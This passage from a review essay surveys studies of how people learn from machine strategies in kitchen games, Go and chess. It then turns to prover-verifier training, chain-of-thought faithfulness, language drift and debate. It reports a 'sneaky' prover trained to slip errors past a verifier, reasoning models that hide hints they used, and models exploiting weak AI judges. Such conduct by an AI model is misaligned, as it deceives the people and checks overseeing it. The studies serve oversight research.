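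The average gains were much smaller. The algorithm's rule saved 0.87 steps with a full staff and 0.68 without the chef, roughly a fifth of the gap between unaided players and perfect play. (The article's main text gives a final average of 22.5 steps for the full-staff rule, which would make that gain larger.) The researchers had estimated that players in general would save 2.1 and 1.8 steps if they adopted the rules.

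The imitation rule made people worse at running the kitchen without the chef, even though it correctly describes part of the best strategy. The server plates faster than the sous-chef, so having the sous-chef plate two burgers makes sense only because the server is busy cooking. Players who had not been told about the cooking had little reason to arrange the rest of the work that way. A rule can therefore accurately describe part of a machine's strategy and still do harm when people combine it with their own habits.

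### Why people resisted the correct rule

Players without a chef were given the rule "Server should cook twice", and they followed it less often than other players followed an incorrect rule, "Server should cook once". The players without a chef had just spent two rounds learning to keep the server away from the grill. One wrote afterwards, "At first I didn't follow it because it seemed counter intuitive since they're slow." That player later ran into trouble, tried the rule and did better. Another tried it twice, did badly both times and stopped using it.

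The popular rule was easy to accept because it required little change. People given no rule had the server cook once about as often as people given the rule. The best earlier players also voted for this rule, so a manager who asked the top performers for advice would have passed on the same mistake.

Players resisted the rule because of its content, not because they distrusted computers. The researchers did not tell them where the rules came from. In a pilot that 90 people completed, labelling the rule as advice from an AI made no significant difference to how many followed it, though so small a pilot could have missed a modest effect. The players' objection to the rule was reasonable given what they had seen, but it was mistaken.

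They could test that objection by playing another round, and the share who followed the algorithm's rule more than doubled over the four rounds without the chef. Workers in a real job may not be able to experiment like this. Trying a strange instruction a few times in a game costs a small bonus, but a hospital that reorganised its shifts to see what happened could harm patients.

Bastani and colleagues then ran a follow-up experiment with 1,496 people to try to get players to follow the rule more often. For the first two rounds without the chef, some players earned the maximum bonus if they followed the rule. Others read that most of the best players had adopted it. Some had both incentives, and another group saw the incorrect "cook once" rule first, as a step toward the correct one.

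By the final round, payment raised compliance by 18 percent compared with showing the rule alone, but saved only 0.4 steps. Payment combined with the social message raised compliance by 13 percent and saved almost no steps. The social message alone raised compliance by 8 percent, and performance was slightly but not significantly worse. The stepping stone had no meaningful effect on compliance. More people followed the rule, but they did not get much better at organising the rest of the kitchen around it.

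None of these groups was told why the server should cook twice. A sentence explaining that the sous-chef couldn't cook everything in time might have helped players accept the rule and plan around it. But it might also have given them more to take in, and having more to take in left learners worse off in some of Ai's earlier experiments.

### Whether players learned more than the rule

The researchers tested whether players had learned more than the rule they were shown by checking whether they also followed rules they had never seen. Players who were told that the server should cook twice became more likely to have the sous-chef plate two burgers and the server chop only one, which are both parts of the best strategy. The other groups learned these parts only if their own rule included them.

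Some of this may have happened simply because players followed the rule. A server who is cooking two burgers has less time to chop or plate, so more of that work falls to the sous-chef whether or not the player understands why. The drop in players having the server cook exactly once is even weaker evidence, since anyone who follows the "cook twice" rule will no longer cook once. The perfect rounds are stronger evidence, because finishing in 34 steps also requires getting the order of the server's first three tasks right and holding back one cooked burger until the last two are ready, neither of which is part of the rule.

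Unlike the grandmaster study, this experiment had the comparison group that Michie's test requires. But the rule stayed on the screen during play, and people kept playing in the same kitchen. The results show that people can work well with a rule in front of them, but not how much of it they would remember without seeing it or could apply elsewhere.

### From a single rule to a full procedure

*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) presents AI-Interpret, a method that turns a machine's learned policy into a flowchart. The flowchart is meant to describe the machine's whole strategy, regardless of what people already did.

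They tested it on a game in which players guide a monkey up a tree along the most rewarding path. There are 12 hidden rewards, and revealing each one costs a dollar. In one version, the rewards near the bottom lie between −4 and 4, while those at the top lie between −48 and 48. A good player looks at the top first and stops searching once they find a 48. The computer's policy has to cover more than 16 million possible states of knowledge, too many for anyone to read through.

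AI-Interpret starts with examples of the policy's decisions and describes each one by yes-or-no features, such as whether a location is on the highest level still unexplored. It groups similar decisions and searches for a short logical formula that reproduces them. If the formula's average reward is below a set share of the original policy's (70 percent in these tests), the method discards the group of decisions that is hardest to describe and tries again. The researchers then translate the formula into questions by hand.

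The user therefore chooses how much performance to give up for simplicity. The discarded decisions may be quirks, but they could also be the policy's responses to unusual situations, and a person reading the flowchart cannot tell that anything is missing. The simplification worked well in this game, where people with flowcharts planned significantly better in all three versions. A fourth experiment found flowcharts more effective than training people with feedback on their choices.

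But the flowcharts were tedious to use, because a player had to think of a location to inspect and then work through the questions to learn whether the strategy allowed it. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) compared them with written instructions on what to do first and when to move on. They gave 42 people one format or the other and asked them only to follow it. The written instructions were easier to follow. With them, 85 percent of clicks matched the strategy and each trial took 21 seconds, compared with 69 percent and 32 seconds for the flowchart. The difference in the scores those clicks would have earned was not statistically significant.

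The researchers had written those instructions themselves. They then built an algorithm that adds an order and stopping conditions to AI-Interpret's formulas, and tested its output on 109 people in two more realistic tasks. In one, people chose among three mortgages after revealing up to three interest rates. Those advised to check the longest-term rates first chose the cheapest mortgage 81 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those without the advice. In the other task, planning a cheap road trip, advice raised the average score from 237 to 276, although only half of the advised group's searches matched the strategy.

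This second experiment had no flowchart group, so the evidence that written steps are easier to follow comes from the 42 people and the handwritten version. As in the kitchen experiment, the advice stayed on the screen. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people understood why long-term rates mattered or simply followed the instructions.

### What a real workplace would add

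Even in the kitchen, which behaves the same way every time and for which a computer can find a very good strategy, people could use only about one rule. In pilot studies, players could not apply combinations of rules, even those that were part of the best strategy. When a job's best strategy depends on several unfamiliar steps at once, there may be no way to simplify it into something a worker can follow.

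The players were online workers who earned ten cents a round plus a bonus for speed. The analysis included only 1,011 of the 1,965 people who attempted the version in which the chef leaves. One reason for exclusion was failing to finish within 45 steps, which a confusing rule could have caused, so the averages may understate the harm a bad rule does.

In most jobs nobody knows the optimal strategy. Bastani and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could instead learn a good one from the records of experienced workers. That could spread the skills of the best workers to newcomers, but it would not necessarily give anyone a superhuman ability. In their kitchen game, fewer than one in a hundred players without the algorithm's rule ran the kitchen perfectly in the final round after the chef left, so the records would have contained very few examples of the strategy worth teaching.

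## How machine-found strategies spread among people and last

The chess and kitchen experiments tested people soon after a lesson that researchers had chosen. Professional Go players chose what to study themselves, and from 2017 they could use free programs stronger than any human player. Their game records show how their play changed over the following years. Tournament rules forbid computer help during a game, so any improvement has to come from what players learned beforehand.

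Go players memorise standard corner sequences called joseki. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that trained without human games, found joseki variations that people had not known. According to *AI Finds A Way*, professionals studied the new variations, which then became normal in top-level competition.

### Better moves and earlier departures from the record

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, pick its own preferred move. They then calculated a Decision Quality Index (DQI) for the move the player actually made:

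$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (w_{\text{AI}} - w_{\text{human}})$$

Here $w_{\text{AI}}$ and $w_{\text{human}}$ are KataGo's estimates of the chance of winning, in percent, after its own move and after the player's. If KataGo's move would give a 52 percent chance and the player's gives 49, the player's move scores 97.

Average quality changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It rose substantially after 2016 and 2017.

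To measure novelty, the researchers found the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in their database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that first differs at move 10, for example, scores 50. The score tends to fall over the years because a growing database contains more sequences to match, but it rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived.

Shin and colleagues then tested whether a move's novelty and quality were connected, using a regression that controls for differences between players and between stages of the game. The table gives the estimates in DQI points, relative to an ordinary move made before superhuman AI.

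| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| The move that first left the record | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Moves that departed from the record of earlier play improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, a difference of about 0.51 points. The new moves had been 0.61 points worse than the others on average, and afterwards they were still 0.09 points worse. Novelty was no advantage in itself, but professionals had become much better at choosing how to depart from what earlier players did.

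### Whether the players had only memorised

A player could improve in this way just by memorising a program's moves. Shin and colleagues tried to rule that out.

About 40 percent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. This is useful evidence that the players were not just memorising AI moves, but it is not decisive, because a player might have memorised KataGo's second choice or a move that another program preferred.

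By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, and nobody could memorise an answer to every such position. Moves 21 to 50 improved anyway. Memory could still have helped, since a player facing an unfamiliar board may recognise a familiar joseki in one corner.

The most persuasive check comes from games that follow KataGo's preferred line until the opponent plays something else. A player who had only memorized the line would then have to think without it. Replies to these unexpected moves also improved after superhuman AI arrived.

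To check the rise in novelty, the researchers added 600,000 moves by a superhuman program to the database, as if they had been played just before 2016. If professionals had simply been copying new ideas from such games, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the rise hardly changed.

Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot fully explain the players' improvement, and their checks support that. But the checks do not show how much of the improvement came from memory, or whether the players could explain what they now did differently.

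The game records also include no comparable group of professionals who played through these years without AI, so nobody knows how play would have developed otherwise. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI made players better by making them more adventurous or improved them in another way. Because KataGo judged the moves, a human idea better than KataGo's would have counted as a mistake.

### Who gained most

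In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) examined 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 professional Go games played from 2015 to 2019. They dated the change to February 2017, when an update to the free program Leela made it the first publicly available program to surpass the best humans. Before that, professionals could study AlphaGo's games and read a scientific article about its algorithm, but they could not use a program that strong to analyze their own positions.

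Move quality was stable until Leela's release and rose immediately afterwards. Before the release, a professional's move gave up an average of 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the best move the researchers' program could find. The gap then shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent. Professionals seem to have learned less from watching a superhuman program win than from having one to practise with. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, which professionals could also practise with but which played well below their level.

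The researchers had no record of which players used the programs, so they compared groups that probably differed in how much they used them. Players under about 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where there was less interest in AlphaGo and players took up AI more slowly. Weaker professionals gained slightly more than stronger ones, with quality rising by up to 49 percent in the bottom groups and up to 45 percent in the top tenth. Younger and older players also differ in other ways, but both groups had followed the same trend before 2017, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

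The younger players' extra gain was largest in the opening, at 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves compared with 0.050 over the first 180. Younger players also became more likely than older ones to choose the move the program rated best. Both findings suggest that a good part of the learning came from studying openings, even if Shin and colleagues are right that it was not all memorised.

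The programs also give no reasons for the moves they suggest. They display three to five moves, the chance of winning after each, and a likely continuation. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how players, before AI, found new strategies by going over top players' games and discussing them. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said in an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues that once the programs were available this discussion "became almost meaningless", though he credited them with limitless help in developing his skills. But players who argue over a move have to give reasons, which others can dispute. When a program shows that a move lowers the chance of winning from 60 to 40 percent, the argument ends without anyone explaining why the move is bad.

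### Less alien than it felt

Go professionals have described the effect of AI as a revolution, as in the book *Fuseki Revolution: How AI Has Changed Go* (fuseki is the opening phase). Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, compared that impression with 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The study measures how much the mix of openings changed from one period to the next, focusing on the first two moves, which largely determine what kind of opening follows.

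The mix changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing at its pre-AlphaGo pace again. Beheim mapped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves and found no new clusters after AlphaGo. Players in Japan in the early twentieth century changed the opening far more, introducing entire families of new strategies, most of which later died out.

This is compatible with the jump in novelty that Shin and colleagues found. A player who starts with a familiar opening and gives an unrecorded reply to the tenth move has done something new by their measure, but the opening still belongs to the same family by Beheim's.

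Programs that trained without human games arrived at openings that people already used. Beheim takes this as evidence of how well generations of players had together worked out how to open the game. It may also help explain why professionals learned from the programs so quickly, since they had to revise only parts of what they knew.

Beheim's measures capture little of the middle of the game, where the change may have been larger. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension, or how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would end up controlling each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas shifted together. They treated these links as a network and used its largest eigenvalue, which grows when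 many parts are strongly connected, as the measure of tension. In a high-tension position, a player cannot settle one fight without affecting several others.

Professional games since 2016 have had more tension than earlier ones, and nearly as much as games between copies of the superhuman program Leela Zero. A general improvement in skill does not explain this, because among ordinary players tension falls as skill rises.

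But the increase began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and levelled off. Cerioli and colleagues link its start to early programs such as Crazy Stone. That is doubtful, since those programs were much weaker than professionals and Choi and colleagues found no benefit from one of them. Online play and large game databases were also changing how professionals studied, and may better explain the early part of the rise.

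People can adopt a machine's style of play faster than they can learn the calculation that supports it. In balanced games, human error rates climb through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while those of computer programs seem to stay low. Players have not fully acquired the machine's ability to manage such positions.

### A strategy passed down five generations

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, compared populations of players who were given access to a machine's strategy with populations who were not, a comparison that the Go records lack.

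The 1,155 participants played a game on "reward networks", each made of 12 points joined by one-way links. Following a link changed the player's score by anything from −50 to +400, and each player had ten moves. They could see only the links leading out of their current point.

A cautious player could look for two points joined by 200-point links and go back and forth between them, earning at most 2,000. The 400-point links were further in, and reaching them meant taking at least three losses of 50. The best possible score was therefore

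$$3 \times (-50) + 7 \times 400 = 2{,}650$$

People who avoid losses are unlikely to discover this strategy. Someone who takes one loss, or even two, and then turns back still hasn't seen a 400-point link, and has apparently learned that taking losses isn't worthwhile. One participant wrote that choosing the negative options "makes no sense, after all."

The machine players were small neural networks that learned by trial and error. They could see no further ahead than the participants, and they also began training by avoiding losses. Their advantage was more practice, since in five minutes they trained on 1,000 of the task's networks while a person completed six. The strategy was therefore out of reach for people with only a few minutes, but a human expert might have found it.

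The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation, and every later player was human. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Participants knew that some of these players might be machines, but not which. They watched the chosen player's solutions to four networks, copied them and then tried the same networks alone. Finally, they solved four new networks, where a memorised route would not help, and these solutions became the lessons for the next generation.

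Fourteen of the 15 human-only populations never found the best strategy. In the other, one person discovered it in the fourth generation and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person in the second generation learned the strategy from a machine. It survived to the last generation in nine of those populations, although only the second generation had watched a machine play.

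"Survived" is a modest standard here, because the researchers counted a generation as having the strategy if just one of its eight players averaged more than 2,000 points. The mixed populations' average lead over the human-only ones shrank from 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the fifth. By then, six of the 15 mixed populations had lost the strategy.

Many participants understood what they had learned. In the mixed populations, about 30 to 50 percent of people in each generation after the first wrote that they accepted losses deliberately. One advised, "Take a loss for the first three moves". Later players never saw these notes, so each generation had to work out the idea from the moves alone.

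They were also more willing to learn from a machine than the kitchen players were to follow a counterintuitive rule. In the second generation of the mixed populations, 90 percent chose a machine as their teacher. They had seen the machine's score, so they had evidence that its strategy worked.

### What makes a discovery last

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine-discovered strategy will change how people solve problems in the long run only if people would struggle to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. In pilot studies, participants found simple strategies without a machine, but could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves.

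The researchers designed the final experiment to meet all three conditions, and removed the roughly 9 percent of networks on which avoiding losses would have scored higher than seeking them. The results show that a strategy can last when all three conditions hold, but not which conditions are necessary, because the researchers did not remove them one at a time.

The researchers explored that question with a computer simulation, again with five generations of eight. They varied how hard the best strategy was to discover and to pass on, and made machines 1,000 times more likely than people to discover it. The machines left a lasting benefit only if people were unlikely to find the strategy themselves but could still learn it from one another. The benefit disappeared if learners copied someone at random instead of the highest scorer.

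Simple arithmetic shows why the choice of teacher matters. Suppose three players in eight know a strategy, and each person they teach has a 70 percent chance of learning it. If people choose teachers at random, the share who know it falls on average from 37.5 percent to about 9 percent after four generations. If everyone can identify a teacher who knows it, the share rises to about 70 percent and stays there. Go players are well placed to identify good teachers, because programs score every move and games soon produce a winner. In professions where results take years or depend heavily on luck, people may not be able to tell whom to copy.

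Brinkmann and colleagues offer AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an illustration of a discovery that people use but cannot learn or preserve. AlphaFold predicts these shapes at a superhuman level, but it has not so far given scientists new intuitions of their own. If scientists lost access to it, they would keep the structures it had already predicted but could not predict others as well. The researchers did not test whether anyone could teach some of what AlphaFold does.

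A strategy that meets all three conditions may still contain its source's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games by leading it into serious blunders. Human players can use the same method without a computer. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later found, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, that some defences stop the known attacks but none stops new attacks adapted to them. Professionals study with KataGo, and Shin and colleagues used it to grade professionals' moves, so an error players learned from KataGo could look like an improvement.

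## Training AI to suit weaker partners and weaker checkers

The grandmasters, kitchen players and Go professionals all learned from machines that developers had not designed for teaching. Developers can also change the machine, accepting a somewhat weaker one if people can do more with it. Researchers have tried this with chess engines that play on the same team as a weak player, and with language models whose solutions a weaker reader has to check.

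### A strong engine with a weak partner

Chess players often copy a move an engine recommends and then find that they can't follow it up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines meant to avoid this. They call an engine skill-compatible if a much weaker player can take over from it at any point and still do well.

Hamade and colleagues tested the engines in two team versions of chess, in which a strong engine and a weak one play on the same side. In the tag-team version, a coin flip before each move decides which engine plays it, and the two cannot consult. In "hand and brain", a variant that people also play, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chooses which knight to move and where. They compare the first version to a self-driving car that may hand control to its driver at any moment, and the second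 to software that shortlists shares for a person to choose from.

The weak player was Maia, a network trained to predict the moves people make, good or bad. This version imitates players rated 1100 on the chess website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile. The engine to beat was Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela played at a superhuman level of about 3050 Elo.

Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela. The "tree" engine searches ahead as AlphaZero does but uses Maia's network, so it looks mainly at moves a weak player would consider. The "attuned" engine is Leela with further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia. The "expector" works out what is likely to happen after the next two coin flips. In the tag-team version, it chooses the move

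$$m^{*}=\arg\max_{m}\;\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{s\in\{00,01,10,11\}} w(m,s)$$

where $s$ records whether the weak player (0) or the strong one (1) makes each of the next two moves, one for each side, and $w(m,s)$ is the resulting chance of winning.

Suppose one move leads to an 80 percent chance of winning if the strong engine plays next for its side, but only 50 percent if Maia does. Another leads to 74 and 68 percent. Leela chooses as if it would play every later move itself, so it takes the first. The coin makes the two cases equally likely, so the first move is really worth 65 percent and the second 71, and the expector takes the second. (The full calculation also averages over who replies for the other side.)

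The table shows each engine's share of the points against a team of Leela and Maia, counting a draw as half a win. The last column shows how the tag-team version of each engine did alone against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Maia's partner | Tag team (%) | Hand and brain (%) | Alone against Leela (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 |
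| A second Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All three engines beat Leela as team leaders, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. The last row rules out the explanation that a weak player simply does better with a partner like itself.

### Help for the partner and traps for the opponent

To find out where the extra points came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered its side's chance of winning. In the tag-team games between the expector's team and Leela's, the expector gave up an average of 0.21 percentage points more per move than Leela (1.37 against 1.16). But its weak partner, Maia, gave up 0.84 percentage points less per move than the identical Maia on Leela's team (3.37 against 4.21).

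Some of that gap came from the expector helping its partner. When Leela replied between the team's two moves, the partner gave up 1.88 points less after an expector move than after a move by Maia. Leela's own moves helped its partner by only 0.12 points on the same measure. The difference mattered most in positions that were nearly won, where one bad move by the weak player could throw away the win.

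The expector also set traps for the weak player on the other team, and it gained more from this than from helping its own partner. A version that looked only for traps scored 62.5 percent, while one that looked only for ways to help its partner scored 57.0 percent. In hand and brain, the tree engine won most often even though its choice of piece led its partner to make slightly worse moves than the partner would have made unprompted. Doctors and engineers who work with AI usually have no weak opponent to trap, so the 57.0 percent result is more relevant to them.

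The weak player gained no control over the decisions, either. In hand and brain it has to move the type of piece the engine names, and in the tag-team version it has to play from positions it did not choose. Maia's network stayed the same throughout, so it played better only because it faced easier positions. A person in its place might learn from those positions, but the experiment could not show that.

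### Unfamiliar partners and human ones

An engine that suits one partner may not suit another. When paired with a Maia that imitates 1900-rated players, the expector built for the weaker Maia scored 53.0 percent in the tag-team version but only 45.5 percent in hand and brain. Engines built for the stronger Maia still beat Leela when paired with the weaker one. Hamade and colleagues suggest that engines built for the weaker partner make riskier moves to exploit errors that better players avoid.

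The expector's results depended on its partner's style as well as its strength. The researchers paired it with 23 networks that each imitate one Lichess player, giving it only a generic Maia of about the right rating as its model of the partner. Its median score was 53.3 percent, and it clearly beat Leela with 18 of the 23. When the partner was a weakened conventional engine that was about as strong as Maia but played very differently, the expector scored 44.0 percent. A developer therefore needs a fairly good model of how the weaker partner behaves, which is easier to get for chess, where millions of games are recorded, than for most professions.

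All of these partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues left tests with people to future work. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) also simulated the human. Shoresh and Loewenstein were interested in the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005 to 2008, where teams of a person and a program consistently took first place although programs were already superhuman. In their simulation, a manager program chose between Maia's move and Leela's whenever the two disagreed. When the teammates were about equally strong, the better of them scored 40 percent alone against another engine. A manager that learned the teammates' strengths from the results of the team's games raised that to 54 percent, while a much stronger chess engine in the manager's role reached only 50. But once Leela was far stronger than Maia, neither manager's team did better than Leela alone.

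*Modeling the Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the study, tested whether Maia still plays like a person in such a team. Maia showed most of the human biases tested, such as favoring captures and checks, but not the bias against moving pieces backwards.

Two studies that did involve people used Maia itself. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants chose a Maia teammate's role as they played. In *Maia-2* (2024), Lichess players played against one of two versions of Maia and asked for a rematch slightly more often with the newer one (41.2 percent against 40.3). Neither study shows whether a person would play better with an engine like the expector.

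### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

Someone who only has to approve an answer needs a solution in which they would notice a mistake. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model at OpenAI, the prover, to write such solutions to grade-school maths problems. The verifier, a much smaller model built with about a thousandth as much computing power, scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

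Ideally, the prover and verifier would meet two conditions. Completeness means that every solution from the helpful prover is correct and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Real networks can only come close to meeting these conditions, and training brings them closer over several rounds.

Each round begins with the verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones using equal numbers of both. The researchers then train the prover, which receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" on each problem. Its reward for a solution is

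$$R=\begin{cases} a\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$V'$ is the verifier's score for the solution, minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The factor $a$ is 1 if the solution fits the role (correct for a helpful prover, incorrect for a sneaky one) and −1 otherwise. The prover therefore gets the most reward for a convincing solution that fits its role. In the next round, a new verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, so the same tricks stop earning high scores.

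OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the study, shows how the sneaky prover's tricks changed. In its example problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the prover correctly made Shawna 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, arriving at 75. A reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss this second error.

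### The accuracy lost for legibility

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover for correctness alone. It became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem several ways in one answer. Late in training, its text was mostly unintelligible.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different stages of both kinds of training. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained for correctness as on the starting model's. With the helpful prover, their accuracy and speed improved from round to round, and by the end they could judge its solutions as well as they judged the starting model's.

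The helpful prover was also more accurate than the starting model, but according to OpenAI it gained only half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. The accuracy a model gives up to make its answers easier to check is called its legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the model trained for correctness alone, a tax of 20 percentage points. Combined with OpenAI's account, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40 percent of the problems.

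The time limit makes these results harder to apply to superhuman systems. Most adults can check grade-school maths given enough time, so the contractors were short of time rather than ability. A reader who lacks the knowledge to follow a proof might gain nothing from tidier steps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues that people may misjudge even a check they have been told to carry out, which weakens guarantees that assume a reliable verifier.

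The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. In both cases, the solutions were not very legible, although Kirchner and colleagues say better settings might have helped. If the method works only within a certain range of ability gaps, it may fail for the systems that most exceed their checkers' abilities. It also requires problems with known answers, so that researchers can tell which solutions to reward.

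The training produces a sneaky prover that is skilled at deception, along with the helpful prover. In a pilot study, contractors caught fewer errors in the sneaky prover's solutions from later rounds. That evidence is weak because only ten people took part. They also saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become tired or careless.

### Legible answers and faithful ones

Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover to write solutions that are easy to check. They say that a solution's legibility does not depend on how the prover reached its answer. For example, a student can copy an answer and then write a correct derivation of it. The teacher can verify the derivation but would be wrong to conclude that the student can solve such problems.

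Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which seems to show how they reached the answer. Researchers test whether the chain of thought is faithful by planting a cue in the question, such as a hint that favours one option. If the cue changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the cue's influence 7 percent of the time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so more often, but still only 59 percent of the time.

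How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Someone who saw the model acknowledge the harmful hints might well assume that it would also acknowledge the helpful ones, and would then credit it with solving puzzles whose answers it had been given.

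*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, without planted cues. For example, a model may contradict itself by giving the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

Other tests alter the reasoning instead of the question. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several, including one that inserts a mistake into the chain of thought. If the final answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on that step. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, proposes changing the factor the model called decisive and checking whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. Developers could also use that check as a training signal.

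DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025 and is far behind the models of late 2026, so its rates may not apply to them.

### Whether written reasoning stays readable

Faithful reasoning is of little use to people who cannot understand it. Users of recent models have complained about their odd phrasing, and some have built translators for it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" is rewritten as "Only owners can merge." The paper also includes reasoning from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 with fragments such as "But forging above", which a translator probably could not make understandable.

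Sullivan and Koller trace this drift to reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. Such training puts no direct pressure on the words before the answer and sets no limit on how far the model's language can drift. A model that learns by imitating written solutions is penalised for straying from them, and Sullivan and Koller prove that this penalty limits the drift.

A model may still keep its ordinary language if it doesn't need to learn anything new. To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school maths through rewards and, separately, by imitation. They then showed other AI models the first part of each chain of thought, without the question, and asked them to guess the final answer. For the Llama and Gemma models, which could solve few of the problems before training, reasoning learned through rewards was harder to follow than reasoning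 learned by imitation. For the Qwen model, which could already solve many of them, there was almost no difference.

Separately trained copies of the Llama and Gemma models also had more trouble following one another's reasoning when they had learned through rewards. So a company can't assume that one model can read another's reasoning just because both were trained the same way. All the readers were small AI models, so the study doesn't measure how well people could follow the text. But it suggests that reasoning is most likely to become unreadable on tasks that are new to the model, where people most need to check it.

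### Debate between models

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, with the second pointing out what the first left out. A weaker judge, either a person or another model, chooses between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had an AI model argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. Questioning a single AI adviser did not help people, but after reading a debate they chose the true statement 57.6 percent of the time, up from 41.3 percent before. The debates corrected many mistaken beliefs, although guessing between two statements would already give 50 percent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. AI judges benefit less reliably. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger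 Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, and in all three the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that a model trained against a critic exploited a weak AI judge's errors less and reached a peak accuracy about 2 percentage points higher. They had to limit the critic's word count, because otherwise it won almost every time by writing at length.

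### Whether legibility must cost capability

The strongest argument that legibility always has a price is another proof by Sullivan and Koller. They define a model's language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

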